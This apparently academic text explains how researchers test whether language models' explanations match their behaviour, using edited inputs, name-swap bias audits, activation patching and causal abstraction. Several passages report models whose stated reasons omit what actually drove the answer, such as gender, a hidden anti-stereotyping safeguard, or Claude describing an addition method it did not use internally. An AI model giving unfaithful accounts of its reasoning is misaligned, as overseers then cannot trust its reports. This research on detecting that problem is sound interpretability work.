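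The models tested were versions of T5 trained to produce both a label and an explanation. Another version of T5 was trained to suggest insertions, and random adjectives and adverbs were also tried. For each text, the search tried several words in several positions until the prediction changed and the explanation contained none of the inserted words.

The search found such a case for 31% to 37% of the texts in natural language inference, depending on the model. It found one for 49% to 59% of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and for 43% to 52% of the texts in a task of spotting the less sensible of two sentences. A manual check of 800 examples found no explanations that mentioned the insertion in other words.

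These percentages are the share of texts for which at least one of many insertions produces a bad explanation, not the share of all explanations that are wrong. A longer search would find more of these texts, while a weaker one would miss some and make the explanations look better than they are.

Atanasova and colleagues point out a more basic problem. An inserted word may change the prediction by making the model give more weight to other words, which the prediction may then depend on. If "blue" made the model give more weight to "tall", for example, an explanation about height would describe the new prediction fairly well, even though adding "blue" set off the change. They expect this to be rare when words are inserted rather than deleted, but they didn't test it. They argue that an explanation should mention the inserted word anyway, because adding it changed the answer.

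An explanation can also easily pass the test without showing what mattered. If it repeats the whole input, it will always contain the inserted word and would get a perfect score.

Their second test builds a new input from the explanation. For one pair labelled neutral, the model explained that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. The researchers then used "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis. If the model had relied on the stated reason, it should have answered neutral again, but it answered that the hypothesis followed from the premise.

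### Comparing cited reasons with measured effects

The inserted-word test only checks whether an explanation mentions one new word. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each piece of information already in the question affects the answer, and how often the model's explanations cite it.

In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different skills. Across 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, only 30% of the time. The 44-point drop is about seven standard errors, too large to be plausibly due to chance. Yet GPT-3.5's explanations cited skills, personality and age, and never mentioned gender.

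To do this for many questions, they use a second language model to list the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages, and to write versions in which one concept is different or missing. The effect of a concept $C$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,P(Y \mid x_{C \to c'})\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\,\big],$$

where $x_{C \to c'}$ is the question with the concept changed to $c'$, $n$ is the number of alternatives and $Y$ is the model's answer. The divergence is the one used earlier for sentences in a chain of reasoning. They then estimate how often the model's explanations present the concept as a reason. A question's score is the correlation between the two across its concepts, so it is high when the model mostly cites the concepts that affect its answers.

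On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. With only 30 questions of each kind, the uncertainty is too large to conclude that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, explains itself best. On the bias questions, for instance, the plausible range is 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

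The individual cases are more informative than the scores. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was "generally incompetent". The models nearly always chose neither man, and the explanations from both GPT models cited the ambiguity of the description. But when Matton and colleagues removed the men's incomes, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help, even though the question was no less ambiguous. The mention of income had apparently triggered a safeguard against stereotyping, which the explanations did not mention.

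One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Removing the description of her mental state on arrival changed Claude's answers the most, with an effect of 0.32. Its explanations never mentioned her mental state but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

This method depends on clean edits, and the model that writes them sometimes makes mistakes. It is also less reliable when concepts carry overlapping information. Removing either concept alone may change nothing, as with "superb" and "moving" in the invented review earlier, and a model that correctly cites both will then seem to have invented its reasons.

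*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) applies the same idea to pictures by altering the visual detail a model cites. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 out of 1 when one language model planned the edits and judged the results, but 0.56 when another did. Dhaini and colleagues likewise found that different measures of faithfulness can give substantially different results. A score from any one measure is therefore a poor basis for calling a model's explanations trustworthy.

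### What a correct prediction shows

A model that passes one of these tests has correctly predicted something about its own output, but it may have done so without any access to the computation that produced the original answer. Llama2 could have edited the résumé successfully just because its training texts link software jobs with computer science degrees. If the same association shapes both its hiring decisions and its edits, the two will usually agree. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be able to pass without modelling itself.

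A simple control would be to have one model write the edits and another classify them. If the second model's label flipped as often as it does with edits it wrote itself, a model could pass the test without any special knowledge of itself. Kalyvas and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Their basic prompt asks for an edit that would change the prediction of "the classifier", without telling the model that it is that classifier.

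*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to this control, but it uses explanations instead of edits. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question, such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how that model would answer about a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The similar patients came from the same dataset and differed in at most two attributes, which avoids the odd texts that inserting words can produce.

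They measure the benefit of an explanation as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, for example, the result is 0.08/0.30, or 27%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

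However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Each model answered each question only once, so some of these reversals may be random, but anyone who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the second choice incorrectly.

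Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. The comparison suggests that a model's explanations contain information about its own behaviour that other models can't supply. But two models that give the same answer about one patient may weigh age or cholesterol differently, and each may simply describe the rule it tends to follow. A model's own description would then predict its other answers better than another model's description would, even if the model wrote it without access to the computation behind its first answer.

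Karvonen and colleagues asked a model directly whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, such as whether renaming the parameters in the `randomNum` script would change the range it gave. They trained models on the measured results of such edits. The trained models became substantially better at predicting the effects of edits in investigations they hadn't seen, including some with prompts from a different source. Karvonen and colleagues say they don't take this as evidence of introspection. A model could learn from the results which kinds of edit usually matter, and a different model trained on the same results might learn it just as well.

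Training on a narrow task can make a model look better at explaining itself than it is. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that training raised a score for the faithfulness of a model's reasoning from 0.47 to 0.82 on questions that contained a planted cue. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method gained 35 points in that setting but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions.

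Finding out whether a model has access to its own computation would take evidence from inside the model. A user who only wants to know what an edit does can find out more reliably by running the edited input than by asking the model. A model's explanation is most useful when it suggests a cause the user hadn't thought of and can then test with an edit.

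## When does a changed prediction mislead about the reason?

Running an edited input shows how the prediction changes, but not which feature of the edit changed it. Suppose someone replaces "Nancy" with "Nichelle" in a question and the model's answer changes. The cause may be that the model associates the two names with different races. But the names also differ in how common they are and in how the model processes them, and either difference could have changed the answer.

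### Edits that change several things at once

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tested one of these other differences, the number of tokens in a name. BERT has a single token for "Nancy" but splits many less common names into several. White names and male names are more likely than others to be single tokens, so a comparison of White and Black names usually also compares single-token names with split ones.

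Researchers put 686 names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, with up to 30 names for each combination of race, gender and number of tokens. For each name, they recorded which words in the wrong answers tended to mislead a BERT model. With "Nichelle" in the question, for example, wrong answers containing "violent" misled it 183 times out of 5,457. They then used these records to predict which of two groups each name came from. If the model treated the groups alike, the predictions would be right about half the time, but for most pairs of groups they were right almost every time.

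It worked for Black and White women's names that were all single tokens, so the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation. Race can't be either, because it also worked for Black women's names with different numbers of tokens. The results were weaker for two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which split even "Nancy" in two. The same name swap can therefore change different things in different models.

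The problem persists in newer models. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Among common names, 64.8% of White men's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of Black women's names. They also paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens, matching each pair on race, gender, frequency and length. Inside the models, the two kinds of name still led to different probabilities for words such as "promising" and "worried". They don't conclude that the tokens caused this, because nobody knows how often each name appeared in the training text.

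One of their examples, the pair "Emily" and "Emilee", would make a useful control. The two names suggest much the same person, but a tokenizer may split only "Emilee" into pieces. If changing "Emily" to "Emilee" moves a hiring score as much as changing "Emily" to "Lakisha" does, race is a poor explanation of the change for "Lakisha".

The general remedy is to make several edits that have only the feature of interest in common. For race, that means using many names, because the quirks of individual names then tend to average out. If the effects of names within a group vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$, using $m$ names per group leaves a standard error of

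$$\sqrt{\frac{2\tau^2}{m}}$$

in the difference between two groups. That is $0.82\tau$ with three names and $0.32\tau$ with 20. Running the same three names again doesn't reduce it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes an audit that showed language models a start-up pitch and varied the founder. It repeated every combination 25 times but had only three names for each gender and origin, which the researchers acknowledge is a low number. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports an experiment with 20 names for each gender and ethnic group.

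Averaging results over many names can't remove a difference that nearly all the names share. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked what their names conveyed and found that impressions of social status varied with race. They therefore treat any difference in a model's decisions as a response to everything the name suggests.

Choosing the pairs carefully can separate some of these features. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models choose between two first names to fill a blank, and balanced the pairs to isolate age and gender. Across 300,000 responses, gender had the largest effect, followed by age, the name's popularity and race. If popularity matters more than race, a name swap meant to test race could mostly measure popularity unless the names are equally popular.

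A different kind of edit can also help, such as stating a patient's race outright instead of relying on a name. Young and Matthews, who used both, also cite research in which dialect alone affected models' decisions. These three cues have little in common apart from what they suggest about a person's background, so if all three move a decision in the same direction, race becomes a much more plausible explanation.

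### Damaged text

An edit can also change a prediction, or fail to change it, because the new text no longer resembles the model's usual input. Deleting words often produces such text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a question as long as the model gave the same answer. In one example, the passage described how Nikola Tesla had used money from an investor, Astor, for his Colorado Springs experiments. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", but the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

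The model's high confidence on "did" reveals little about how it handles a complete question, and does not show that it relied on that word. Feng and colleagues attribute the high confidence to neural networks being overconfident, especially on inputs unlike their training data. The shortened questions meant little to people, whose score on this task fell from 81 to 32 out of 100. When people compared these questions with ones that had lost words at random, they preferred each kind about half the time.

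In another of their examples, a passage stated where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised. The question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. Deleting "Broncos" made the question unanswerable, but the model's answer and confidence didn't change. The model may have ignored the team's name all along, or it may have used the name when it was there and guessed when it was missing. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would distinguish these explanations, because the question would still be normal English but would have a different right answer.

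An earlier objection to deleting words was that nobody can tell whether a prediction got worse because the text lost information or because it had become unfamiliar. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for one particular trained model, removing the words clearly did cause the change. They think the problem is that people expect a word's importance to reflect what the model learned from its training data.

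One example is a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. A word's importance is measured by replacing it with BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word, and comparing the predictions. The classifier never saw the mask token alone while learning this task, so its response depends largely on its starting weights and on randomness in training. The importance score therefore partly reflects these factors rather than the word's sentiment.

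The method of deletion may also affect how important a word looks. Hase and colleagues removed the same words from film-review sentences in five ways. When they replaced the words' vectors with zeros, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower than when they used the marker.

One remedy is to also train the model on texts with most of their words removed, so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar. This raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points on average. But retraining produces a new model, so it doesn't help explain one that is already in use, and users of a commercial service can't retrain its model.

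For an existing model, replacing words with other real words is usually better than deleting them. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that hiding or deleting words often made a text off-distribution for a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, but using replacements written by a separate editing model didn't. *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2021) suggests checking edited inputs numerically, for example by measuring how uncertain the model is about them.

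A replacement word adds its own meaning. Changing "a great film" to "a tedious film" removes praise and adds criticism, so it doesn't measure the effect of "great" alone. Changing it to "a French film" removes the praise without adding much. Most deletions leave an unnatural phrase, but deleting "great" leaves "a film", which is normal. If all three edits lower the probability of "positive", unnatural wording is unlikely to be the cause.

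### Words that can stand in for each other

Sometimes the prediction stays the same after an edit even though the removed word mattered. For example, a classifier might label a review negative if it contains at least one strongly critical word, with any further ones having no effect. The table shows the log-odds of the negative class.

| Review | Log-odds | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
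| This dreadful, awful film is set in Paris. | 3 | 0.95 |
| This awful film is set in Paris. | 3 | 0.95 |
| This dreadful film is set in Paris. | 3 | 0.95 |
| This film is set in Paris. | −2 | 0.12 |

Together, "dreadful" and "awful" account for the whole prediction, but someone who deleted one word at a time would conclude that neither had any influence. Looking at probabilities instead of labels wouldn't help, because the probability doesn't change until both words are deleted. In the earlier review with "superb" and "moving", deleting one word at least lowered the probability.

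To measure how much the effect of one word depends on another, a researcher needs all four texts. Let $L_{11}$ be the log-odds with both words, $L_{10}$ and $L_{01}$ the log-odds with only one of them, and $L_{00}$ the log-odds with neither. The interaction is

$$I = L_{11} - L_{10} - L_{01} + L_{00}.$$

For "dreadful" and "awful", the interaction is $3 - 3 - 3 - 2 = -5$. The negative sign means the words overlap, so together they add less than the sum of their separate effects. For "superb" and "moving", whose effects simply add up, the interaction is $3 - 1 - 1 - 1 = 0$. The same calculation with probabilities gives −0.24 for that pair, which wrongly suggests an overlap, so log-odds are safer for finding interactions.

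An interaction can also be positive. Suppose a spam filter flags a message only if it contains both a link and a request for money, with log-odds of 3 for such messages and −3 for all others. Adding only one of these to a harmless message that has neither doesn't change the prediction, but adding both raises the probability of "spam" from 0.05 to 0.95, an interaction of 6 in log-odds. Someone who started from the spam message would instead find that deleting either part removes the flag, and might think that each part was decisive by itself. The same filter can therefore give different impressions depending on the starting text.

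Real models show similar effects. One of Feng and colleagues' questions asked which company had won a free advertisement in a contest run by the software brand QuickBooks. At one stage, "advertisement" was the most important remaining word, judging by how far the model's confidence fell without it. After they deleted "QuickBooks", it became the least important, a change that a single importance score would have hidden.

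Redundancy is especially common in long texts. Zheng and Pamuksuz (2024), in *SCENE*, point out that changing a few words of praise in a long, enthusiastic film review is unlikely to flip its label. They replace the words with alternatives suggested by BERT and measure the change in probability, whether or not the label flips. This works when many words each contribute a little, but it would still miss "dreadful" and "awful" if either word alone is enough to keep the prediction the same.

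The remedy for complete redundancy is to test words in groups. A long text has too many groups to test them all, so Hase and colleagues searched for sets of words using two measures. *Sufficiency* is the loss of confidence when the model sees only the chosen words, and it should be low. *Comprehensiveness* is the loss when the model sees everything else, and it should be high. In the example above, "dreadful" alone would have a low sufficiency score, as it should, but its comprehensiveness score would also be low because "awful" would still be there.

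In natural language inference, keeping only the words that LIME ranked highest lowered BERT's confidence by 20 points on average, while the best search found sets of the same size that did not lower it. The comparison favours the search because it looks directly for sets that score well, whereas LIME doesn't. Some of the apparently sufficient sets may also have worked only because the original models were overconfident on fragments, a weakness Feng and colleagues would recognise. With models trained on damaged texts, even the best search lowered confidence by 14 points.

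### Which edit appears on the screen

In other cases a prediction is easy to flip, and many small edits will do it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, give an example from natural language inference. The premise is "A group of men riding bicycles in a line", and the hypothesis "The men riding together" follows from it. Their program produced five edits, each of which changes either the premise or the hypothesis:

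| Part edited | New text | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The men are professionals. | neutral |
| Hypothesis | The men ride to work. | neutral |
| Hypothesis | The men riding horses. | contradiction |
| Premise | A group of men sitting in a crowded cafe. | contradiction |
| Premise | A group of men riding separately in a crowded bus. | contradiction |

The program keeps an edit only if a classifier also predicts the new label, so all five edits should have changed that classifier's prediction. A user who saw only the edit with the horses might say that the prediction depended on the bicycles, while one who saw only the last edit might say that it depended on the men being together. Both could be right, because the hypothesis follows only if several conditions all hold, so breaking any one of them changes the label.

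The edit that a tool displays depends partly on how the tool searches. Wen and colleagues' program rewrites the words with the largest gradients, as MiCE does, so it will rarely show an edit to a word with a small gradient, even if that edit would also flip the label. Even the smallest edit may not be unique. Feng and colleagues' search often found several equally short versions of the same text.

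Different search methods can also produce shortest versions of very different lengths. Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Minimization*, used three methods to shorten 60 prompts, averaging 128 words, while keeping the output of Llama 3.1 8B similar. The shortened prompts averaged 4%, 8% and 22% of the original length, or roughly five, ten and 28 words. The outputs had almost the same average similarity to the originals, between 0.88 and 0.89 on a scale that usually ends at 1. These scores may reflect the similarity measure as much as the prompts, since five words seem unlikely to preserve most of the instructions in a 128-word prompt. Still, anyone who ran only the third method would have taken its 28 words for the essential part of the prompt.

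A tool can reduce this problem by showing several edits in different parts of the text and explaining how it chose them.

### The edits people think of

When people write the edits themselves, their own expectations determine what they change. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied edits by crowd workers who had to change a text just enough to change its correct label. For natural language inference, they sorted 6,896 edits into six types. Replacing a short phrase accounted for 40% of them, swapping individual words for 23% and inserting words for 21%. Only 5% changed a number or quantity, and 3% changed a negation. In a set of yes/no reading questions, fewer than 1% of the edits only deleted something.

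In one of their examples, the premise mentions two children eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis makes it false, but so does changing "two" to "three". Someone who only edits the verb will find that it affects the prediction, but won't learn whether the number does too.

Joshi and He studied whether training on these edits makes models more robust. They trained RoBERTa on 700 ordinary examples and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on the other types. After training on insertions, it got 79% of new insertions right but only 55% of changed negations. A model trained on the same amount of ordinary data got 69% of the negations right. They also proved, for a simplified linear model, that training on edits to only some of the relevant features can be worse than using no edits, because the model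 treats the unedited features as irrelevant.

This evidence is about training data, but applying it to people investigating a finished model seems reasonable because user studies of people probing models found similar habits, such as concentrating on words with high salience scores. The six types describe the form of an edit, and a single type, such as replacing a phrase, can cover many features. The counts therefore show that people favour certain kinds of edit, but not how many of a model's features they miss.

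People's editing habits can also create misleading patterns. The crowd workers' edits made the link between negation words and the label "contradiction" stronger than it was in the original data. Likewise, an investigator who writes every contradiction by adding "not" can't tell whether the model recognises contradictions or just reacts to "not". The investigator can reduce this risk by listing the possible types of edit beforehand and trying some of each. A program such as Polyjuice can also suggest edits that the investigator hadn't considered.

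### Testing a hypothesis with edits

The following procedure guards against all of these mistakes. The example here is MiCE's edit from "7/10" to "4/10", which raised the suspicion that a film-review classifier relies on numerical ratings.

1. **Write down the hypothesis, its rivals and what each predicts.** If the classifier relies on ratings, lowering the rating should lower the log-odds of "positive". Rival explanations are that it reacts to any change of number, or to any change near the end of a review.
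2. **Choose new texts.** The review that suggested the hypothesis can't also confirm it. Use a random sample of reviews with ratings.
3. **Make several edits that share the feature.** Besides "4/10", try "four out of ten" and "two stars out of five". If only the first has an effect, the classifier may have learned particular strings of characters and not ratings in general.
4. **Make edits that should have no effect.** Change a film's running time from 107 to 104 minutes, or reword the last sentence without changing its meaning. These edits should be as large as the real ones and in similar places.
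5. **Test combinations.** Pair high and low ratings with praise and criticism, which gives four versions of each review. The rating may matter only when the rest of the review is mixed.
6. **Compare the two kinds of edit within each text.** For models that generate text by sampling, also run the original several times to allow for sampling noise.

The comparison in the last step is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\Delta L_i^{\text{rating}} - \Delta L_i^{\text{control}}\big),$$

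where $\Delta L_i$ is the change in log-odds for review $i$. Suppose lower ratings reduce the log-odds by 1.8 on average. If changing the running time reduces them by 0.1, the hypothesis has passed a serious test. If changing the running time reduces them by 1.6, most of the effect has nothing to do with ratings, even though every rating edit did what the hypothesis predicted.

Edits that are expected to have no effect are easy to leave out because they seem uninteresting. The clinical audit by Purkayastha and colleagues included none. Adding an opening like "A 45-year-old patient presents with" would have shown how many answers changed just because of the extra words. To test whether asking a model to reason step by step affects its decisions, Morla and colleagues also tried an instruction of the same length that didn't ask for reasoning. If the two instructions change the decisions equally,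 the effect can't be attributed to the request to reason.

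## Does the pattern of predictions reveal the mechanism inside the model?

Different mechanisms can produce the same predictions, even if every edit is clean and every measured effect is real. A toy classifier with only four input sentences shows this. It labels a sentence negative if it contains exactly one of the words "not" and "bad", a rule known as exclusive or (XOR).

Let $a$ mean that the sentence contains "not" and $b$ that it contains "bad". A counting program could compute the label as "($a$ or $b$) and not ($a$ and $b$)", checking whether the sentence contains at least one of the words and whether it contains both. A case-by-case program could instead compute "($a$ and not $b$) or ($b$ and not $a$)", checking for each word without the other. The table shows the result of each check, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

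| Sentence | Counting: at least one | Counting: both | Cases: only "not" | Cases: only "bad" | Label from either program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film is good. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | positive |
| The film is not good. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | negative |
| The film is bad. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | negative |
| The film is not bad. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | positive |

The programs make the same prediction for every possible input, so editing the input can't show which one is running. But their intermediate steps differ. After its checks, the counting program has the same values for "not good" and "bad" and no record of which word it found, whereas the case-by-case program keeps that record.

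So models can make the same predictions without reasoning in the same way, contrary to a common assumption. This also seems to happen in real networks. According to *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), training constrains a model's outputs but generally not how it computes them, and separately trained networks often behave alike but differ internally. Cognitive scientists face the same problem when a language model gives the same answers as people. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that the model may compute those answers differently than people do.

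### Mechanisms that differ on an untried text

Real models accept far more than four inputs, so another edit can often distinguish two mechanisms if someone thinks to try it. For example, two sentiment models might both add 2 to the log-odds of "positive" for "good", subtract 2 for "bad" and add nothing for any other word. In one model, "not" reverses the score of the next word, while in the other it reverses the score of the next word that expresses an opinion.

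| Phrase | "Not" reverses the next word | "Not" reverses the next opinion word |
|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 2 |
| not good | −2 | −2 |
| bad | −2 | −2 |
| not bad | 2 | 2 |
| not very good | 2 | −2 |

Someone who tried only "good", "bad" and their negations would find no difference between the two models, even in their exact scores. On "not very good", the model that reverses the word after "not" applies the reversal to "very", where it has no effect, and gives "positive" a probability of 0.88. The other model gives it 0.12.

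That edit settles the choice between these two models, but a third model might handle "not very good" correctly and fail on "not what I'd call good". Nobody can try every text, so an untested phrase may always reveal another difference.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies the argument to models' explanations of their own answers. If a change to the input alters a model's answer but the model's explanation doesn't mention the change, the model may not have used the changed words when it generated the explanation, or it may have used them without naming them. Both would produce the same transcript, so we can't tell which happened by reading more transcripts of this kind.

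### What the predictions do establish

A clean edit that changes the prediction shows that the model responds to that difference in that text. Some value inside the model must have changed too, or the output would have stayed the same. If scrambling a review flips its label, for example, the model must somehow represent word order.

Predictions can also rule out whole families of mechanisms. Let $L_{ab}$ be the log-odds of "negative" in the XOR example, so that $L_{10}$ belongs to "The film is not good." If the classifier added up a fixed score for each word, the interaction between the two words would be zero, so

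$$L_{00} + L_{11} = L_{10} + L_{01}.$$

But under these labels, both terms on the left are below zero and both on the right are above zero, so the two sides can't be equal. These four predictions therefore rule out every additive classifier, whatever points it gives each word. However, we can't use them to tell the counting program from the case-by-case program, because both predict all four labels correctly.

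The rule "negative if exactly one of the words is present" also predicts every label, but it doesn't describe any steps. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) applies the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between phenomenal and explanatory models to such cases. A phenomenal model describes how outputs depend on inputs, while an explanatory model also describes what produces the outputs. Most findings from edited inputs in this field are phenomenal models, and some are very good.

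### Activation patching

Researchers have to look inside the network to distinguish between mechanisms that give the same outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this work mechanistic interpretability and argues that safety-critical uses need it as well as behavioural tests. Mechanistic interpretability often starts from the same pairs of original and edited inputs.

One common method is *activation patching*. An activation is a value, usually a list of numbers, that part of the network computes while processing an input. Patching copies an activation from the run on one input into the run on another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with two landmarks:

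1. Run the model on the original prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the edited prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the edited prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the value saved from the original prompt.
4. See how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeat the process with other activations.

A good measure of the output is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it works like the log-odds used earlier. If $m$ is this difference, the recovery score is

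$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{edited}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{edited}}}.$$

Suppose $m$ is 3 for the original prompt, −1 for the edited prompt and 2 after patching. Then

$$R = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = 0.75,$$

so copying that one activation has closed three quarters of the gap. The choice of scale matters here as well. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the probabilities of "Paris" would be 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88, and the same formula would give 0.90.

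A score of 0 means patching had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original difference. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that scores can fall outside this range. In the example, a patched difference of 4 would give 1.25. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a patch can raise the difference just by damaging the model, which lowers the score of "Rome". They recommend checking the two answers separately.

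### Edits that suit patching

Patching finds only the parts of a network that respond to the edit, so the choice of edit determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda start from the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Changing the landmark to the Louvre helps locate where the model deals with landmarks, and translating the prompt into Italian helps locate where it represents the language. Neither edit would reveal a part that only recognises that the answer should be a place, because the answer is a place in every version.

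The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that their positions match. Deleting "not" from the gangster-movie sentence would shift every later word by one position. Replacing "not" with "really" avoids this if the model's tokenizer encodes each word as a single token.

Some researchers add random noise to the vectors that represent the words instead of editing the words themselves. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing words, using 145 pairs of factual prompts, to find which layers (successive stages of the network) mattered most when GPT-2 XL recalled the facts. The effect of the most important layers was two to five times as large with noise as with replaced words. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal computation, much as deleting words can, and recommend replacing words instead.

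The direction of copying matters too. Copying original values into the edited run shows whether they are *sufficient* to restore the original output, while copying edited values into the original run shows whether the original values were *necessary* for it. If either of two parts can produce the original output alone, replacing one of them in the original run leaves the output unchanged, just as deleting only "dreadful" did when "awful" remained. But restoring either part in the edited run restores the output.

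Some networks also have backup parts that become active only when another part fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Disabling the main part would then make it look only about 30% as important as it is.

Anything computed late in the network already includes the results of earlier steps, so restoring it can restore the answer even if it only passes those results on. A high recovery score therefore doesn't show that the patched part performs the important computation. To claim that a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers need to test the algorithm's steps.

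### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. A researcher proposes the algorithm, specifies which part of the network holds each of its intermediate values, and copies those values from one run to another. If the proposal is right, the network's output after each swap should match the algorithm's output after the same swap. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that activation patching can be used to make these swaps.

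The XOR programs show why swapping internal values can reveal a mechanism when editing the input does not. Suppose someone runs the counting program on "The film is not bad" and saves the value of "at least one", which is 1. They then run it on "The film is good" and change "at least one" from 0 to the saved 1. The value of "both" stays at 0, so the program outputs "negative", even though it labels each sentence positive without the swap.

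In the case-by-case program, every check gives 0 for both sentences, so copying any check's value from one sentence to the other changes nothing. The programs give the same output for every input but respond differently to this swap.

Researchers can run the same kind of test on a language model. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used prompts that ask whether an item costs between two given prices. A natural algorithm would check whether the item costs more than the lower price and less than the upper one, and answer "yes" if both are true. An item that is too cheap fails only the check against the lower price, which an item that is too expensive passes. If the model uses this algorithm, copying the result of that check from the expensive item's run into the cheap item's run should turn a "no" into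 a "yes".

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. A large network rarely agrees perfectly with the algorithm, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this accuracy to measure how closely the two match.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of internal evidence showing something that outputs alone could not. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models from 2024, calculates 36 + 59.

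Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the network. It consists of 30 million *features*, artificial neurons that often respond to one recognisable concept, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers then traced which features had contributed to the answer and drew the connections as a graph.

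The graph contained parallel paths. One estimated the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. Another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate doesn't need to be accurate, since any estimate between 90 and 100 gives the same answer.

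When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before.

Claude's answers alone can't show which method it used, because both methods give the correct sum for any two numbers. Some mistakes would also fit either method. If Claude had answered 85, it might have forgotten to carry the 1 or estimated the size of the sum poorly.

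The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to check whether Claude itself works this way. In one test, they gave Claude an academic reference to volume 36 of a journal. Claude predicted 1995, which is 1959 + 36, and the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active although the text contained no sum. When they swapped in the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", Claude predicted 1998 instead.

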